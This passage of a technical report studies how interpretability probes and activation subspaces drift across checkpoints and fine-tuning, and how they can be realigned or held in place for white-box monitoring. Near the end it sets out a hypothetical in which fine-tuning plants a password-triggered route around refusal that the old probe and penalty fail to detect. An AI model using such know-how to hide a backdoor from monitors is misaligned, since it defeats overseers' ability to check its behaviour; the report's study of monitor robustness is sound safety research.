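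Some evidence suggests that how fast subspaces move depends on the stage of training. Structure changes fastest in about the first percent of pretraining, when learning rates are usually near their highest and the model still has most to learn. No experiment separates these causes. No one has used the same method to measure how many degrees a given variable's activation direction turns per step in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

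### How closely to space checkpoints

How close together the checkpoints need to be depends on whether researchers can identify the subspace separately at each one. With labelled prompts, they can compute the harmfulness direction at any checkpoint as a difference of means, so the spacing affects only how precisely they can date a change. Sparse autoencoder features have no such labels, so researchers who train a separate autoencoder at every checkpoint have to match features by similarity. This is unreliable because even two autoencoders trained on the same activations learn partly different features. A crosscoder fitted to all checkpoints together avoids the matching, but it can't show what happened between checkpoints.

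Checkpoints can date a change only if the interval between them is shorter than the change. A ten-step interval was short enough to follow the trait values under LoRA but too long under full fine-tuning, where most of the movement happened before the first checkpoint. It was also too long to establish whether the monitor's alarm usually came slightly before the misaligned answers. In pretraining, the public Pythia checkpoints come at powers of two up to step 512 and then every 1,000 steps. Only the step 1,000 checkpoint falls within the period when the readout changes most.

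If drift comes from random updates at a constant learning rate, the distance the weights move grows with √t. Moving twice as far then takes four times as many steps, so checkpoints can be further apart later in a run. Luo and colleagues used about 280 logarithmically spaced checkpoints over up to ten million steps, each roughly 6% later than the one before. If the learning rate η changes during the run, checkpoints are better spaced by the sum of η for steady movement, or of η² for random drift, than by the number of steps.

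Very close checkpoints have a problem of their own, because the change between them may be smaller than the noise in fitting a direction.

High similarity between neighbours also doesn't mean that a direction has stayed in place. Suppose each checkpoint's direction has a cosine of 0.98 with the previous one, a turn of 11.5°. If every turn is in a new random direction, the expected cosines multiply, and after ten checkpoints the cosine with the original is

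0.98¹⁰ = 0.82

or about 35°. If all the turns continue in the same plane, the total is 115°, and if they alternate, the direction ends up where it began. Someone who wants to keep using an old probe therefore has to compare each checkpoint with the one on which the probe was fitted, as well as with its neighbour.

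## Can a subspace be held in place or realigned?

An auditor needs only to be able to run both versions of the model to repair an old probe or subspace after each update. A developer can also train the new version so that the subspace stays where it was or keeps its role.

### Mapping new activations onto old ones

Resetting a failed probe's threshold can't repair its ranking, and refitting the probe takes new labels. A learned map between the two versions can repair both the ranking and the threshold without labels. The auditor runs the same ordinary text through both versions and uses regression to find a matrix M and a vector b such that

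h_old ≈ M h_new + b

If the old probe has weights w and offset c, its score on a mapped activation is

w·(M h_new + b) + c = (Mᵀw)·h_new + (w·b + c)

The map thus gives the probe a new direction, Mᵀw, and a new offset. If an update only added the same vector to every activation, M is the identity matrix and b subtracts that vector, so the old threshold is correct again.

Duan ranked possible repairs from least to most demanding, starting with realigning the activations without labels and ending with retraining the probe with labels. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and realignment without labels repaired them all. Together with the results from his refitted probes, this is good evidence that light fine-tuning mostly moves information instead of erasing it.

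A map can still fail in two ways. Regression minimises the total error over the activation, so the map may fit the directions with the most variance well and miss a variable that accounts for a thousandth of it. The map may also hide a real change. Nutter and colleagues trained models that came to treat invented companies as real. A map fitted on prompts about those companies could translate the new activations back into the old ones, and the truth probe would show no change.

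### Describing an activation by its angles to anchors

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid fitting a map at all. They choose a fixed set of inputs, called anchors, and run them through the model. They then describe any other input x by the cosines between its activation and those of the k anchors:

r(x) = (cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(a_k)))

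A second model processes the same anchors and produces its own list. The lists have the same length and order even if the models differ in width, so a probe trained on the first model's lists can run on the second's.

Suppose the second model's activations are the first model's, rotated by 90° and doubled in length. The last column of the table adds the vector (8, 0) to each of them.

| | First model | Turned and doubled | Also shifted by (8, 0) |
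|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 4) | (8, 4) |
| Anchor 2 | (4, 3) | (−6, 8) | (2, 8) |
| Input x | (3, 4) | (−8, 6) | (0, 6) |
| Relative representation of x | (0.60, 0.96) | (0.60, 0.96) | (0.45, 0.97) |

Rotating or rescaling the vectors leaves the cosines unchanged, but shifting them does not. Moschella and colleagues point out that many networks centre their activations, which removes shifts. They tested the method on two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, which different researchers had trained on different data. The average cosine between the two vectors for the same word was 0.01 in raw coordinates and 0.86 in coordinates based on 300 anchors.

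Stretching and shearing also change cosines, and Lee and Kondor's theorem allows two equivalent models to differ in both ways. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) uses the whitened inner product instead. In its standard form, this is uᵀΣ⁻¹v, where u and v are centred activations and Σ is the covariance of the activations. If an invertible matrix M transforms the activations, u becomes Mu, v becomes Mv and Σ becomes MΣMᵀ, so the product stays the same. However, Σ⁻¹ magnifies directions in which activations barely vary, including those that contain mostly noise.

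### Carrying a probe from Llama to Mistral

Bakker and Louizos (October 2026) applied the idea to probes for language models in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They used angles instead of cosines and joined the activations from all layers into one long vector, so there is no need to match layers between models. Moving a probe to a new model requires running that model once on the anchors, without labels.

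Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and number of layers, so an ordinary probe trained on one can run on the other as a control. The table gives the mean AUC over both directions of transfer.

| What the probe predicts | Raw coordinates | Relative coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to trivia questions | 0.480 | 0.940 |
| Answers to "Is this reply safe?" | 0.639 | 0.843 |
| Whether a safety classifier will call the model's reply unsafe | 0.497 | 0.744 |

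The first two tasks used 300 anchors and the third used 600. Raw coordinates did little better than guessing, as expected for separately trained models. The second row averages results from probes for the answer the model will choose and probes for the correct answer. Relative coordinates raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.94 for the chosen answer, but only from 0.54 to 0.75 for the correct one. On one collection of prompts, the probe from Llama reached 0.829 on Mistral, but the probe from Mistral reached only 0.429 on Llama, a failure that the third row does not show.

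Transfer between other pairs of models can be unpredictable. Probes trained on other models to predict whether a mathematics solution would be correct scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.787. A probe for correct answers transferred well from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one (0.948), but transfer in the other direction was no better than chance. Bakker and Louizos also found that the similarity of the two models' anchor angles correlated only weakly with AUC (0.15), so an auditor can't rely on geometry to decide which transfers to trust and still needs some labelled examples.

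They also repeated part of Duan's experiment, fine-tuning two Qwen models to refuse harmful requests. On the 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary probes lost 0.048 to 0.081 in AUC, while probes on relative coordinates lost at most 0.012. This smaller loss may be due to the number of layers rather than the relative coordinates. The probes on relative coordinates combined six layers, while each ordinary probe used one, and single-layer probes on relative coordinates lost more than the ordinary ones. The anchors' activations also came from the model before the update, so a rotation of the updated model's activations would have changed their angles to the anchors. Running the anchors through the updated model should fix that problem, but it didn't consistently help the six-layer probes. Testing an ordinary probe on all six layers would show how much of the gain comes from the extra layers.

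### What a successful map leaves open

If a probe trained on one model works on a second after a map aligns their activations, the two models arrange some information in compatible ways, but the second may not use it. In the idle-signal successor from the start of the report, harmful requests move from (1, 0) to (1, 1). A map can send them back, so the old probe works perfectly, but pushing activations along the mapped direction still has no effect on refusal because the later layer ignores both coordinates.

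Relative representations are even harder to test causally. The 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B contain 131,072 activation entries, which Bakker and Louizos reduce to 300 angles. Many different changes to the activations would produce the same change in the angles, so a successful probe doesn't identify a subspace to patch.

A fitted matrix does allow interventions, but *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) shows that probes and steering vectors need different rules. To move from model A to model B, a steering vector v and a probe w become

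v_B = M_A→B v_A and w_B = (M_B→A)ᵀ w_A

Suppose model A's activations are (x, y) and model B's are (x + y, y). A probe that reads y points along (0, 1) in both models. Raising y by 1 without changing x requires adding (0, 1) in A but (1, 1) in B, which is 45° from the probe's direction. Adding (0, 1) in B would raise y by 1 but also lower x by 1. If the map from A to B were a rotation, the probe's direction and the direction to add would still match in B.

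Researchers have transferred steering vectors between models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved vectors that change the language of a reply from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also steered a larger model with vectors from a smaller one, and found that mapping sparse autoencoder coefficients worked better than mapping activations. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) maps an activation to the model that has a steering vector, applies the vector there and maps the change back to the original model.

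*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) has a particularly good design for such tests. It fits a rotation on one set of concepts, then steers with others that share no word stems with the first set. The controls are the receiving model's own vector, a random direction and a rotation fitted on wrongly paired concepts. Success in such a test shows that the second model responds to the direction, but not that the model normally sets and reads a variable there. The same limit applies within a single model.

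### Training the new model with the old reader

Image search systems have had the same problem for years. They store an embedding, a vector that summarises an image, for every image in their index. Switching to a new embedding model usually makes the stored vectors useless, and recomputing them can mean processing billions of images. In *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (2020), Shen, Xiong and colleagues trained the new model so that its embeddings could be compared directly with the old ones.

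Their method, backward-compatible training, keeps the classifier that the old model had learned on top of its embeddings. The new model must perform well with its own classifier and with the frozen old one:

L = L(new classifier, new embedding) + λ L(old classifier, new embedding)

They compared this with a simpler penalty on the squared distance between the new and old embeddings of each image. The old face-recognition model was trained on half of the people in the training data, and the new one on all of them. The table gives the percentage of correct matches at a fixed rate of false matches.

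| Query embeddings compared with stored embeddings | Two faces | Search in an index |
|---|---|---|
| Old with old | 77.9 | 59.3 |
| New with old, trained independently | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| New with old, distance penalty | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| New with old, old classifier in the loss | 80.3 | 67.2 |
| New with new, old classifier in the loss | 85.4 | 73.9 |
| New with new, no constraint | 87.0 | 76.9 |

The distance penalty is meant to hold every coordinate in place, and it failed almost completely. Shen and colleagues suggest that it is too local and restrictive. The old classifier constrains only what is needed to use the embedding. Parnas likewise wanted an interface to specify only what other modules need. His second design specified an order of rotations that no other module used, and the distance penalty similarly constrains more than necessary.

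Compatibility lowered scores by 1.6 points in comparisons of two faces and by 3.0 points in search. A third version, trained with the second version's classifier, was also compatible with the first. It scored 54.0 against the first version's embeddings, better than the first version alone (41.5) but worse than the second (56.3). The method failed when the new model could produce only non-negative embeddings, and in one case where the two models were trained with different losses.

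Later work found larger drawbacks. *Darwinian Model Upgrades* (2022) reports a significant loss when new embeddings are compared with each other, and *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023) criticises later variants for making embeddings less discriminative. In *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems*, Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues (2021) left the new model unconstrained. They stored extra information with each old embedding and learned a map from old to new, which improved retrieval on ImageNet by 18.1% over backward-compatible training. *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings* (2022) presents a method that learns a map from new to old and keeps embeddings usable over several updates. The recent methods for carrying probes between language models also rely on learned maps.

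Like the old classifier, an auditor's probe is frozen and reads the new model's representations from outside. A developer could therefore add the probe's loss to the fine-tuning objective. But a language model's own later layers also read them, and training can change those layers.

### Training a subspace to play a role

In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) constrain what the model's later layers do with a value. Their method, interchange intervention training, fixes the location in advance and trains the network's weights until patching there has the predicted effect. The loss has the same form as in distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a rotation instead of the weights.

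Their small example is a network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are true. With inputs p and q of 0 or 1, it computes

h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q, h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1 is positive. It is right on all four inputs. Now suppose h₁ stands for p and h₂ for q. Take the base (1, 0) and copy h₂ from the source (0, 1). Both variables should then be true, but 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, so the network answers "false". Its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 81.25%. One training step on such a patch changes the weights slightly, and the same sum becomes about 0.13. IIA rises to 100%, and the network still answers all four inputs correctly.

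If the loss reaches zero for every pair of inputs, the causal model correctly predicts the effect of every such patch. Geiger and colleagues applied the method to images, navigation commands and sentence pairs, and report better results than with multi-task training or data augmentation. *pyvene* (2024), a software library for interventions, supports the same training at layer 8 of GPT-2's residual stream. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses the method to forecast glucose levels in patients with type 1 diabetes, and stresses that results depend on which part of the network the researcher assigns to each variable. To keep a subspace's role through later updates, a developer would have to include this loss in each update, because ordinary training does not penalize changes in the effect of patches.

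### Fine-tuning within chosen directions

A constraint can also be applied to LoRA, which corrects a weight matrix by adding a product BA. The columns of B determine the directions in which the correction can write. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, choose those directions before training. They find the sparse autoencoder features whose activity differs most between safe and unsafe replies, combine the features' directions into a 16-dimensional safety subspace, and initialize B in that subspace. An optional penalty discourages activations outside the subspace.

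They used the Grassmann distance to measure how far B's subspace moved during training. This distance is usually the square root of the sum of the squared principal angles, in radians, so it can't exceed about 6.3 for 16-dimensional subspaces.

| Training of Gemma-2-2B | Grassmann distance | Average angle | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | not reported | not reported | 87.6% |
| Started in the safety subspace | 3.27 | 40.8° | 96.8% |
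| Started there, with the penalty | 0.82 | 10.2° | 95.2% |

The penalty kept B much closer to its starting point and cost 1.6 percentage points of safe replies. The starting point matters more for safety than the penalty does. Wang and colleagues tested general abilities only without the penalty, so its full cost is unknown. It could be large, because the penalty is

‖P h‖²

where P keeps the part of the activation h outside the safety subspace. That part contains nearly everything else the model represents.

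The reduction in movement needs replication. With the penalty, both the distance and the angle are a quarter of their values without it, to the last printed digit, in all three models tested. Six separate measurements would be unlikely to agree so closely.

Even if the figures are right, they describe only the adapter's weights. Activations can change along a direction even when the weights that write to it stay fixed. This happened when Nadaf blocked weight updates along the persona subspace and misalignment formed anyway.

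### When the computation moves elsewhere

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the harm-and-refusal model from the start of the report and penalises any change in x. The early layer keeps setting x to 1 for harmful requests. It also learns to set y to 1 for harmful requests that don't mention a certain password, and the later layer learns to refuse when y is 1, whatever the value of x. The old probe still detects every harmful request, and the penalty is zero. But the model now answers harmful requests that mention the password, and patching x no longer affects refusal.

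Adding the old probe's loss would not prevent this, because the probe still works. Interchange intervention training would penalise it, because patching x should change refusal but doesn't. However, the patching loss can be zero even for a subspace that the network doesn't use in normal runs. In the three-unit network that Makelov and colleagues used, patching a mix of two idle units has exactly the intended effect, although the third unit carries the value in normal runs. Training that mix to play the role would change nothing, because the loss is already zero. The loss therefore needs to be combined with a check that removing the subspace damages the behaviour, and with a penalty on unnatural activations like the one Grant and colleagues proposed.

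Each subspace held in place also leaves fewer dimensions for new learning. In Alpaca, Boundless DAS used 200 to 400 of 4,096 dimensions for each variable. Twenty mutually perpendicular subspaces of 200 dimensions each would take up 4,000, leaving only 96. Letting the subspaces overlap uses fewer dimensions, but then an update to one variable can disturb another. A developer can hold a few important variables in place this way, but probably not every variable an auditor might want to read.
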